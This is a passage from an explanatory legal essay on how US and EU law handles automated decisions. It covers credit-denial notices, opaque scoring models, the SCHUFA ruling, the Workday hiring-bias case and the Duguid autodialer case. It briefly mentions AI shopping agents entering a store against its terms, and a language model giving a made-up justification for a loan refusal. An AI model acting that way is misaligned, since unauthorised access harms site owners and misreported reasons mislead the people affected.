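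Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, arguing that the ruling weakened owners' ability to protect their sites from the "rogue actions" of AI agents (MLex, 2026). The court left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Because the August ruling depended on the record, new facts about how the assistant works could change the result.

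Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent violates the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Many of those customers have probably never read the conditions. Under UETA, they might be bound by them, including the rule against unauthorised agents, even if an AI agent had clicked "I agree" for them.

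## Credit decisions made by algorithm

Lenders have used software to judge applicants for decades, so credit law had to deal with automated decisions long before AI agents began making purchases for people. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. In 1976 Congress added a requirement that lenders explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the detailed rules in Regulation B.

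### Who must give reasons, and what they must say

The U.S. Code defines a creditor as anyone who regularly extends, renews, continues or arranges credit, or who buys a loan and takes part in the credit decision. Regulation B is a little broader and covers any person who regularly "participates in a credit decision", including by setting the terms. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, that can include an investor who influences the decision by indicating whether it would buy the loan. Car dealers and others who only pass applications to lenders must obey the ban on discrimination but do not have to explain refusals. Because "person" includes corporations, a bank cannot avoid these rules by saying that a program made the decision.

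A lender takes "adverse action" when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. It must then give the applicant an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the notice to state what the lender did, the lender's name and address, the applicant's rights under ECOA and the federal agency that supervises the lender. The notice must also give the specific reasons for the decision or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

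A lender must give "specific" reasons and indicate the principal ones. It cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. But it does not have to say why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

### A refusal and a notice that fails

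Suppose Elena applies for a $12,000 loan. The lender's model awards points for four factors, and she needs 155 to pass. The lender compares her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, one of the methods the CFPB's commentary accepts for choosing which reasons to give for a denial.

| Factor | Elena | Applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 62 | 60 | None |
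| Occupation | 11 | 38 | 27 |
| Shops where she uses her card | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Time at her address | 25 | 27 | 2 |
| Total | 118 | 160 | 42 |

The CFPB publishes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons for denying credit. Neither Elena's occupation nor her shopping closely matches any reason this lender usually ticks, so its system picks the nearest one, and her notice lists insufficient income for the amount she requested. Income was the only factor on which she did better than the people who passed. If she believes the notice, she might ask for a smaller loan or take a second job, but the model would still lower her score because she works as a lighting designer.

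The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) discusses almost the same case. It concludes that a lender that refuses someone credit because of their profession would probably break the law by giving insufficient income as the reason, even if it regards the profession as a guide to future earnings. The lender should change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason.

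Elena's second reason needs similar care. Under the circular, "purchasing history" is too vague a reason for a lender to give when it cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop. The lender would be expected to give details such as the type of shop or goods. Lenders have apparently used such data for a long time. In 2008 the FTC sued the credit card company CompuCredit, alleging that it reduced people's credit after they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

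A proper notice to Elena would therefore name her occupation and, for example, her purchases at pawn shops. It would not explain why being a lighting designer counted against her, and she could not reasonably change careers to get a loan. But she could correct the lender if it had recorded the wrong occupation, and she would have something to show a lawyer if she suspected discrimination.

### The claim that a model is too complex to explain

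Elena's scorecard is easy to explain because each factor has its own points, but in many machine-learning models the effect of one factor depends on the others. A model might count her occupation against her only because she also moved recently and shops at pawn shops, so changing any one of these facts would have got her the loan. It is then unclear which fact was the principal reason, and a lender could argue that no accurate answer exists.

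The lender asks for leniency because its software, unlike a loan officer, cannot give reasons for its decisions. This is the opposite of arguing that the software should be treated as a human.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) rejected the argument that a lender need not give reasons for an adverse credit decision if it does not understand its own methods. It did not name a lender that had made this argument. The duty to give reasons applies whatever technology the lender uses, so a lender may not use a complex model if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons.

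Lenders with complex models often rely on a second program that estimates each factor's influence, for example by recalculating the score with one fact changed. The 2022 circular says that these estimates only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible for the most opaque models. This condition is demanding because two estimation methods can rank the same applicant's factors in a different order, and the circular does not say how close an approximation has to be. The commentary allows any method that gives results similar to the comparison in Elena's table, but that comparison can't be made for a model that doesn't assign separate points to each factor.

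Lenders could fairly object that a loan officer's reasons are approximations too. An officer who disliked an applicant's manner may sincerely write "short employment history" on the form. Regulation B does not excuse that either, because the officer's reason would be false, and Congress required reasons partly because motives might be hidden.

The duty is also stricter than the FDA's approach to software for doctors, which only requires the software to show evidence that a doctor can check. Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be the factors it actually considered or scored. If a language model refuses Elena and then writes a sensible justification, the lender has not met this requirement unless the justification matches the actual reasons for the refusal.

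### The claim that a score is only an input

Many lenders buy their scores. The company that calculates them can make a mere-tool claim, saying that it supplies a number and somebody else decides. In the United States this claim works fairly well, because ECOA puts the duty to explain on creditors. A company whose score is one of several things a bank considers does not obviously take part in the decision. A company that also sets the pass mark and the interest rate, for a bank that always follows them, is much closer to the regulation's "participates in a credit decision". Even then, since *Loper Bright*, the company could argue in court that this phrase goes beyond the statute.

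A bank still has to explain why it refused credit when another company calculated the score. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), lets a bank use a scoring system built by someone else but makes the bank responsible for validating the system on its own data. Telling applicants that they failed the score is not a sufficient reason, whoever calculated it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender to disclose a credit score it relied on, with up to four key factors that lowered the score. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary, listing those factors does not satisfy ECOA. If the bank refused an applicant because of late payments on their credit report, the notice has to say so.

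A bank therefore needs the scoring company to reveal which factors affected its score. If the company refuses, perhaps to protect a trade secret, the bank cannot comply, but it can find another supplier. The applicant cannot choose the scoring company and usually has no contract with it. Neither circular says when a scoring company itself becomes a creditor, although courts have begun to consider a similar question about vendors of hiring software.

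### After the CFPB withdrew its guidance

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives the general reasons that guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that the bureau was cutting back its enforcement anyway. It also criticizes much of the guidance for misreading statutes, but its example concerns fees for account information, not credit notices. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The bureau's page for the 2023 circular now has only a notice that the content "has been archived" (CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023)).

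The circulars are no longer the bureau's position, but most of the duties they described still apply. The circulars were policy statements that created no legal requirements. ECOA requires lenders to give specific reasons and makes no exception for complex models. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low, and an appendix adds that ticking the closest factor on the sample form is not enough to comply. The bureau's 2026 amendments to Regulation B dealt with other matters. As of August 2026, the commentary on the regulation still required lenders to disclose the factors "actually considered or scored", so Elena's notice still does not comply.

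When the FTC's staff withdrew the soundboard letter, an exemption ended. The CFPB withdrew only an explanation of a duty, and the duty remains.

The withdrawal mainly reduced companies' risk of punishment, because the bureau said it would not prioritise cases against those that depart from the guidance. Applicants can still sue, and the bureau pointed out that the FTC and the states share much of its authority. NCLC (2025) explains to consumer lawyers how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in litigation, though judges will presumably give less weight to a view that the agency has dropped. The withdrawal matters most where the regulation is least explicit, such as on how precisely a lender must describe someone's shopping.

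### Discrimination that nobody intended

The reason for a refusal can be unlawful even if the notice states it truthfully. Suppose the shops that lower Elena's score are mostly in Black neighbourhoods. Race is not an input to the model, and nobody at the lender chose the factor for its racial effect, but the model refuses far more Black applicants. Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic.

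For decades Regulation B allowed disparate-impact claims under the "effects test". In a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, the CFPB removed the test and stated that ECOA does not provide for it. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this is the first time in nearly fifty years that the regulator has taken this position. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

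The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* still prohibits a neutral factor that works as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, but only if someone designed or applied it "with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that ground. This makes the rule human-targeted, since it depends on a person's intent, whereas the earlier effects test was function-based and depended on what a lending practice did to people. The change favors lenders whose models select their own factors from thousands of possibilities, because the developers may not know that a model counts shopping in certain streets. An applicant might argue that if a lender learns of a factor's effect on a protected group and keeps the factor, it intends that effect, but a lender can know about an effect without wanting it.

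The bureau also amended the commentary on scoring systems. An older version said that these systems generally treat applicants objectively, but warned that their neutral factors "could nonetheless be subject to challenge under the effects test". The bureau deleted the warning and kept the remark about objectivity.

The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the wording that supports disparate-impact claims under some other discrimination laws, as WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* reports. Opponents can point to the old regulation, which relied on ECOA's legislative history to conclude that Congress had intended an effects test. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide that question themselves,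 and those who start from the statute's words may find the bureau's textual argument attractive.

Several cases could test the question. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the civil rights group National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit. A lawyer for the plaintiffs said that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms, in "AI-enhanced financial products". Even if the plaintiffs win, ECOA protects lenders who followed the rule in good faith before a court held it invalid.

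Lenders also remain exposed to claims under other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. Some states have their own rules, including New Jersey, which recently adopted one on disparate impact. The Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down the New Jersey rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

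### Scoring systems and judgmental systems

Regulation B also contains a mechanism-based rule, because it treats lenders differently depending on how they evaluate people. A credit scoring system judges applicants "mechanically", from key attributes of the person and the transaction. The regulation trusts such a system more if it meets four conditions:

1. It draws on data comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
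2. Somebody developed it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes.
3. Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

Every other way of evaluating applicants is a "judgmental system".

The classification affects, for example, how a lender may use an applicant's age. A validated scoring system may give a 24-year-old fewer points than a 45-year-old simply because of age. The only limit is that people aged 62 or over must do at least as well as the most favoured younger group. A loan officer may not refuse the 24-year-old for being young, even if the officer's hunch is as accurate as the statistics. The officer may use age only to interpret something else in the file, such as a short employment record, which means less when the applicant has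 only just started work.

The CFPB does not let a lender avoid the limits on using age by combining a scoring system with a loan officer's judgment. If the system refers an applicant to an officer, the score can include age, but the officer cannot consider it directly. Neither the scoring system nor the officer can use other protected traits, such as race and sex, as variables.

The distinction is defensible, since a statistical model can be tested, unlike most hunches. But it reverses the usual incentives, because a lender that wants to use age benefits from showing that its system works mechanically, whereas callers want to show that their software converses like a person.

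Because "judgmental" covers every system that fails the four conditions, an algorithm that nobody has properly validated counts as a judgmental system even if no human judgment is involved. Under the commentary, the reasons for a refusal by such a system must come from factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". A lender might object that its algorithm refused Elena and that no person reviewed anything. That objection should fail, since Regulation B counts the lending company as a person and requires the reasons in every case to reflect the factors the creditor actually considered. Still, the drafters evidently had in mind a loan officer reviewing a file.

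### Where a language model would fall

A lender might give a general-purpose language model Elena's bank statements and ask whether to approve the loan. The model is software, but it would very probably be a judgmental system. Its maker trained it mostly on general text rather than on records of people who did and did not repay loans, and did not develop it to evaluate creditworthiness, so it fails the first two conditions however well it predicts.

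The lender would then have to keep the model from using age directly, which is difficult. Deleting the date of birth would still leave clues to age in the documents, such as a graduation year or a pension payment. The lender could run the same application with different ages to see whether the answer changes, but this would not catch the model inferring age from a clue the lender had overlooked.

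The answer would be different if the lender trained the model further on its own lending history and regularly tested its predictions on later applicants. Such a model might satisfy all four conditions and could then use age. The lender would still have to show that the model does not penalise people over 62, even though there would be no table of points to check. It would arguably also have to validate the system again for each new version of the underlying model.

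A lender could also use the language model only to sort Elena's card payments into categories and feed them to an ordinary scorecard. The scorecard could qualify as a scoring system, and the reasons for a refusal would be easy to read from it. But if the language model labelled a jeweller as a pawn shop, the notice would accurately report the factor used, even though the factor was wrong. Elena might notice the error if the lender named the type of shop.

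### SCHUFA and the decision that nobody made

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

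SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will pay their debts. A lender refused credit to a person whom the court papers call OQ after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. When OQ asked SCHUFA about its data, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

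If SCHUFA was right, Article 22 might have applied to neither SCHUFA nor the lender. SCHUFA's processing was automated, but SCHUFA said it made no decision. The lender made the decision, but could say that an employee was involved, so the decision was not solely automated. Both descriptions are plausible, but together they would leave OQ without the Article 22 right. Unlike Larkfield, the hypothetical insurance seller that tried to escape two laws by describing one product in two ways, SCHUFA and the lender would escape one law by dividing the work between them.

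The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), on 7 December 2023. It reasoned in four steps:

1. "Decision" in the GDPR is a broad term and can include calculating a score.
2. SCHUFA calculates the score by automated profiling, which Article 22 expressly mentions.
3. The score affects people significantly, because the German court had found that a poor one leads banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.
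4. A narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 and leave a gap in protection. The person could not get the required explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one.

The court therefore held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The test depends on the score's effect on the applicant, regardless of what the companies' contract says about who decides.

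The court's test is also vague, because it does not specify how often a bank must follow a score to draw strongly on it. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is harder to classify a bank that overrides the score in a third of cases. Records of overrides would be good evidence, but a scoring company usually does not hold them, so it may not know whether Article 22 applies to its own work. The ruling also gives banks a reason to write a second factor besides the score into every file, and regulators would have to check whether that factor ever changes a result.

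The judgment did not ban credit scores. The court left the German judges to decide whether a national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring and so brought it within one of the exceptions.

### What an explanation has to contain in Europe

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, concerned the right to an explanation of an automated credit decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Dun & Bradstreet resisted giving more details, citing trade secrecy.

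The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The company could instead explain how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation case by case, and national law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

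Under this judgment, Elena might learn that she would have passed with the same income but a different occupation. An American notice need only name her occupation as a reason. But the American duty covers refusals by loan officers as well as by software, and lenders must send the notice without being asked. The European right to information about the logic applies to automated decisions, and the person has to request the information.

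Both systems require companies to explain credit decisions even when the algorithm is complex. The European court does not consider an explanation adequate just because it is technically complete. This is sensible, since a company could disclose its formula and leave CK no better informed.

### The EU's newer credit rules

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. It requires their makers to manage risks, test the quality of their data, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Before using such a system, a lender must assess its effect on fundamental rights. People can ask the lender to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them.

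The Act has a limited exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision, for instance because they only do preparatory work. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and predicting how someone will handle their debts is profiling. A scoring company therefore cannot use the exemption by calling its score an input.

Lawmakers originally intended these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027.

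Member states had to apply their national versions of a revised consumer credit directive sooner, from 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation and a review of the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a lender may avoid it by having an employee make a genuine final decision. Under the directive, the consumer keeps these rights even when an employee makes the final decision.

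## Hiring software and the employer's responsibility

US employment law, like credit law, applies its duties to particular kinds of company. Credit law requires a "creditor" to explain a refusal, and employment law forbids an "employer" to discriminate against job applicants. Companies that sell hiring software say they employ none of the people their programs assess. *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, tests whether a rejected applicant can sue such a company anyway.

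### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's hiring platform and been rejected every time. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that the rejections often came within minutes. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, when probably no one was reading applications.

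Employers collect applications through Workday's forms and databases, and they can also switch on its AI features. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application and grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleges that Workday's AI learned from biased data, such as the make-up of an employer's existing staff, and so disadvantages Black, older and disabled people. He sued in February 2023 on behalf of himself and others, naming only Workday as a defendant.

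Workday's main defence is that it only sells a software tool and its customers do the hiring. This defence has hardly changed. In a November 2026 filing, the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

### Employer, employment agency or agent

The relevant federal statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex among other things; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act. They restrict employers and employment agencies but do not mention software vendors. Mobley did not claim that Workday was his prospective employer in the ordinary sense, so he needed another way to bring it under the statutes.

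He first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. The amended version also argued that Workday was an "indirect employer" because it controlled access to jobs at other companies, and that it was the employers' agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting him on the employment agency and agent theories.

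On 12 July 2024, Lin rejected the employment agency theory, which the EEOC had supported. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, explains that she did so because the statutes define an agency as someone who procures employees for an employer. Phoning people about a vacancy would count as procuring, but processing their applications does not. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, and Workday became involved only after he had decided to apply.

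The agent theory succeeded because the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin relied on *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984), in which another federal appeals court had held that an agent can itself be liable if the employer delegates traditional employer functions to it. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions. Mobley could also quote Workday's website, which promised to reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". That promise undercut Workday's claim to sell only a tool, as the marketing of the bankruptcy software had in *Reynoso*.

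Workday objected that if vendors could be agents, the narrower definition of an employment agency would serve no purpose. Lin answered that an employment agency must not discriminate when it refers people for jobs, whereas an employer's agent takes on the employer's duties in hiring, firing and pay. Because she accepted the agent theory, she did not decide whether Workday was an indirect employer.

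The agent in this ruling is Workday, the corporation, whereas contract law's "electronic agent" is a program that is only its user's instrument. Lin therefore did not have to treat software as a person, and arguing that its software "is not a person", as OpenAI did about its chatbot, would not have helped Workday.

### Why the court compared software with human screeners

Lin wrote that treating "software decisionmakers" differently from human ones would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* quotes her as also considering Workday's role "no less significant because it allegedly happens through artificial intelligence". Here the claim that software is functionally equivalent to a human is used against a company instead of by one.

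Suppose a retailer pays an outside firm to screen its job applications, and the firm's forty clerks reject older people more often without good reason. Rejected applicants can sue the firm as the retailer's agent. The firm then replaces the clerks with a program that rejects exactly the same people. If software vendors were exempt, the firm would save forty salaries and escape the lawsuit, even though nothing had changed for the applicants.

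The word "potentially" matters because the retailer would still be liable for its own hiring. Before a hearing in May 2024, Lin asked the parties whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out everybody who had attended a historically Black college. If only employers could be liable, one that bought the service without knowing this might still have to defend its effects on Black applicants, but the only company that intended the discrimination would not. An applicant in Mobley's position would also have to bring a hundred lawsuits over one program, without knowing which employers had used it.

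The best feature of the ruling is that when an employer delegates part of its hiring to a consultant, a subsidiary or a program, the company that takes on the work also takes on the duty not to discriminate.

### The spreadsheet limit

Lin did not hold that every vendor is an agent. In one example, an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview anyone above a cut-off. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable as an agent, because the employer alone chose the rule and delegated nothing. Lin repeated the example in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), and said that Workday would be in the same position if it only applied criteria its customers had selected.

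If a warehouse hiring forklift drivers uses an application form that rejects everyone who answers "no" to a question about a forklift licence, the warehouse made the rule and the software applied it. If the software instead reads each résumé, grades the applicant's skills and hides the low grades from the recruiter, the vendor's model has done part of the recruiter's job. The case is harder when the recruiter can see everyone's grade and may ignore it. Lin's reasoning covers that case too, at least for now, because she asks whether the software participates in the decision, and software can participate by grading applicants without rejecting any of them.

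The limit exposes a weakness in Mobley's evidence. Lin inferred possible discrimination from the number and timing of his rejections, his allegations about biased training data, and published research on biased algorithms. But the licence question would also reject an applicant instantly at 1:50 a.m. The timing is good evidence that a machine rejected him, but not that the machine applied Workday's judgment rather than the employer's.

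Epstein Becker Green suggests that vendors could reduce their risk by making sure that employers always control how the tool is used. This is a sensible result if recruiters actually assess the applicants, but if they open only the files marked "strong", the vendor has shifted the responsibility only formally.

### Weaknesses of the agent theory

The July 2024 ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding whether Mobley's allegations were true. Lin had to assume they were, and a trial court's reading of a statute does not bind other judges. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has a bad effect is not the same as intending it. His disparate-impact claims, which do not require proof of intent, remained.

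Congress wrote "any agent" in 1964 with people in mind, and courts disagree about the phrase's legal effect. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Lin, held in *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993) that it makes employers liable for their supervisors' acts but does not let workers sue the supervisors personally. *Miller* does not settle whether workers can sue Workday, which is a large company rather than an individual supervisor, but it makes the phrase a weaker basis for suing a vendor. In ordinary legal usage, an agent also agrees to act for someone else under that person's control. An employer that turns on a feature by ticking a box may not think it has appointed an agent, and Workday offers the same features to thousands of customers.

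The theory does not depend on the EEOC, since Lin took it from the wording of the statutes and an earlier court decision. The agency's support has since become less reliable. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC's guidance on AI in hiring was deleted, and that an executive order of April 2025 told the agency to stop using disparate impact. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never brought its own case against an employer's use of AI. Private plaintiffs can still rely on the theory, so lawsuits like Mobley's now matter more.

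Employers and vendors can also blame each other. Mobley sued no employer, so Lin did not have to decide how far an employer is responsible for a tool it bought. An employer might say the vendor designed the model and would not explain it, while Workday says recruiters make every decision. In principle, neither argument should work, because calling the vendor an agent adds a defendant without releasing the employer. Sellers quotes lawyers who say the EEOC holds employers responsible for their vendors' mistakes. In the *SCHUFA* case, the European court had to treat a credit score as a decision to close a gap in legal protection, but here both the vendor and the employer may be liable.

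In practice, applicants start without the evidence they need to show that older people did worse. The employer has the applicants' records, and the vendor has the model that produced the output. Workday told the court that its contracts forbid it to look at applicants' personal data, except under a court order.

### The age-discrimination collective

On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, in which people who want to take part must sign up. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". She defined that phrase with three conditions:

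1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received the result, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday argued that nobody could meet this definition because its software does not recommend or screen out anyone. Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and to the grades that Candidate Skills Match produces. Workday also said that its AI cannot reject an applicant unless the employer participates in some way. Lin replied that even if this were true, someone with a "low" score could still have been denied a recommendation.

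The company next argued that each employer uses the features differently. Lin held that the central question, whether the AI recommendations disadvantage people over 40, was the same for everyone, however much weight an employer gave them. Under the *SCHUFA* test for credit scores, by contrast, it matters whether a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Lin's approach makes it easier for people to sue together, but it postpones the question of whether the recommendations changed anyone's chances.

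Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and warned that notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. The 1.1 billion includes applications that no AI assessed, so it is a poor guide to how many people qualify. The standard for certification at this stage is lenient, and certification only meant that people could receive a notice inviting them to join the case. In July 2025 Lin refused to exclude applicants whom Workday had screened with newly acquired technology, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people had joined by November 2026.

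### The rulings of 2026

On 6 March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the ADEA protects only existing employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact. The full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have both read the law that way, but their decisions do not bind a court in California. Workday also argued that *Loper Bright* had undermined a 2017 California decision in favour of applicants. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin disagreed because the 2017 court had not deferred to an agency, and that she found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive in any case. She later refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, so no appeals court has yet reviewed this ruling or the agent theory.

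On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California law from people outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. The state's highest court had already held, in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under California's employment discrimination law. That gives the agent theory a firmer basis there than under federal law. Lin also let the plaintiffs argue that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in work history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

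Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This answers an accusation of deliberate discrimination better than one of disparate impact, because a program without health data can still disadvantage people who have had cancer by marking down career breaks. The company also said it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. But a judge had ruled a few weeks earlier that attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot check the tests.

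### Workday's attempt to break up the group

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to dissolve the age collective. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes of applicants alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny summarises its main arguments:

- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people, no evidence shows that the AI scored them at all.
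- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained none, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.
- The three features at issue came from two different companies, which trained them on different data.
- Recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge whether Workday was an agent only job by job.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

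The point about the expert is the most damaging if it is accurate, because a disparate-impact claim requires proof that the practice caused the disparity. The comparison of employers is weaker evidence. Most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no reply, so finding both outcomes in both groups of employers does not show whether older people fared worse where the AI was on. Testing that would require rejection rates by age. But the comparison does weaken the original inference, because if Mobley's applications followed the same split, about four in five of his rejections came from employers that had not enabled any of the features.

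For its job-by-job argument, Workday needs to show only that some employers delegate decisions to its software and others ignore it, not that the software is always a mere tool. If Lin agrees, Workday could still legally be an agent, but 15,000 people would each have to prove it separately, and few would find that worth the cost. In January 2026 Lin said the evidence suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360. Both motions are due to be heard on 9 March 2027.

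## Defining a regulated technology by how it works or by what it does

Judge Lin let the case against Workday continue because of what its software allegedly did for employers, regardless of the code behind it. Judges can take that approach only if the statute's wording allows it. In two U.S. Supreme Court cases, about dialling machines and television over the internet, a company relied on the technical details of its system. The argument succeeded in the first case and failed in the second, largely because Congress had written the first rule around a mechanism and the second around an activity.

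### Facebook's login alerts

In 2014, Facebook texted Noah Duguid several times that someone had tried to log in to an account, though he had never had one, possibly because his phone number had once belonged to a Facebook user. Unable to stop the messages, he sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's rule on calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system". Under the Act's definition, such a system must be able to "store or produce" phone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and must then be able to dial them. Facebook's system stored numbers that its users had entered and did not generate any.

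In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), Duguid argued that the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" in the legal definition of an autodialer applied only to "produce", so any machine that stored numbers and dialled them automatically would count as one. All nine justices rejected this reading. Justice Sotomayor wrote that Congress had defined the equipment both by "what it must do" and by "how it must do it".

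In 1991, machines that dialled numbers at random or in sequence could block emergency lines and tie up every line in an office at once. Sotomayor thought Congress had used "a scalpel" on those problems. Duguid's reading would also have covered nearly every modern mobile phone, since phones store and dial numbers too. Duguid replied that a phone needs a person to operate it. Sotomayor answered that every device needs some human intervention, and declined to decide "how much automation is too much". If Larkfield, the hypothetical insurance seller, argued that its AI voice converses well enough to escape the TCPA, it would be asking a judge to make much the same kind of decision.

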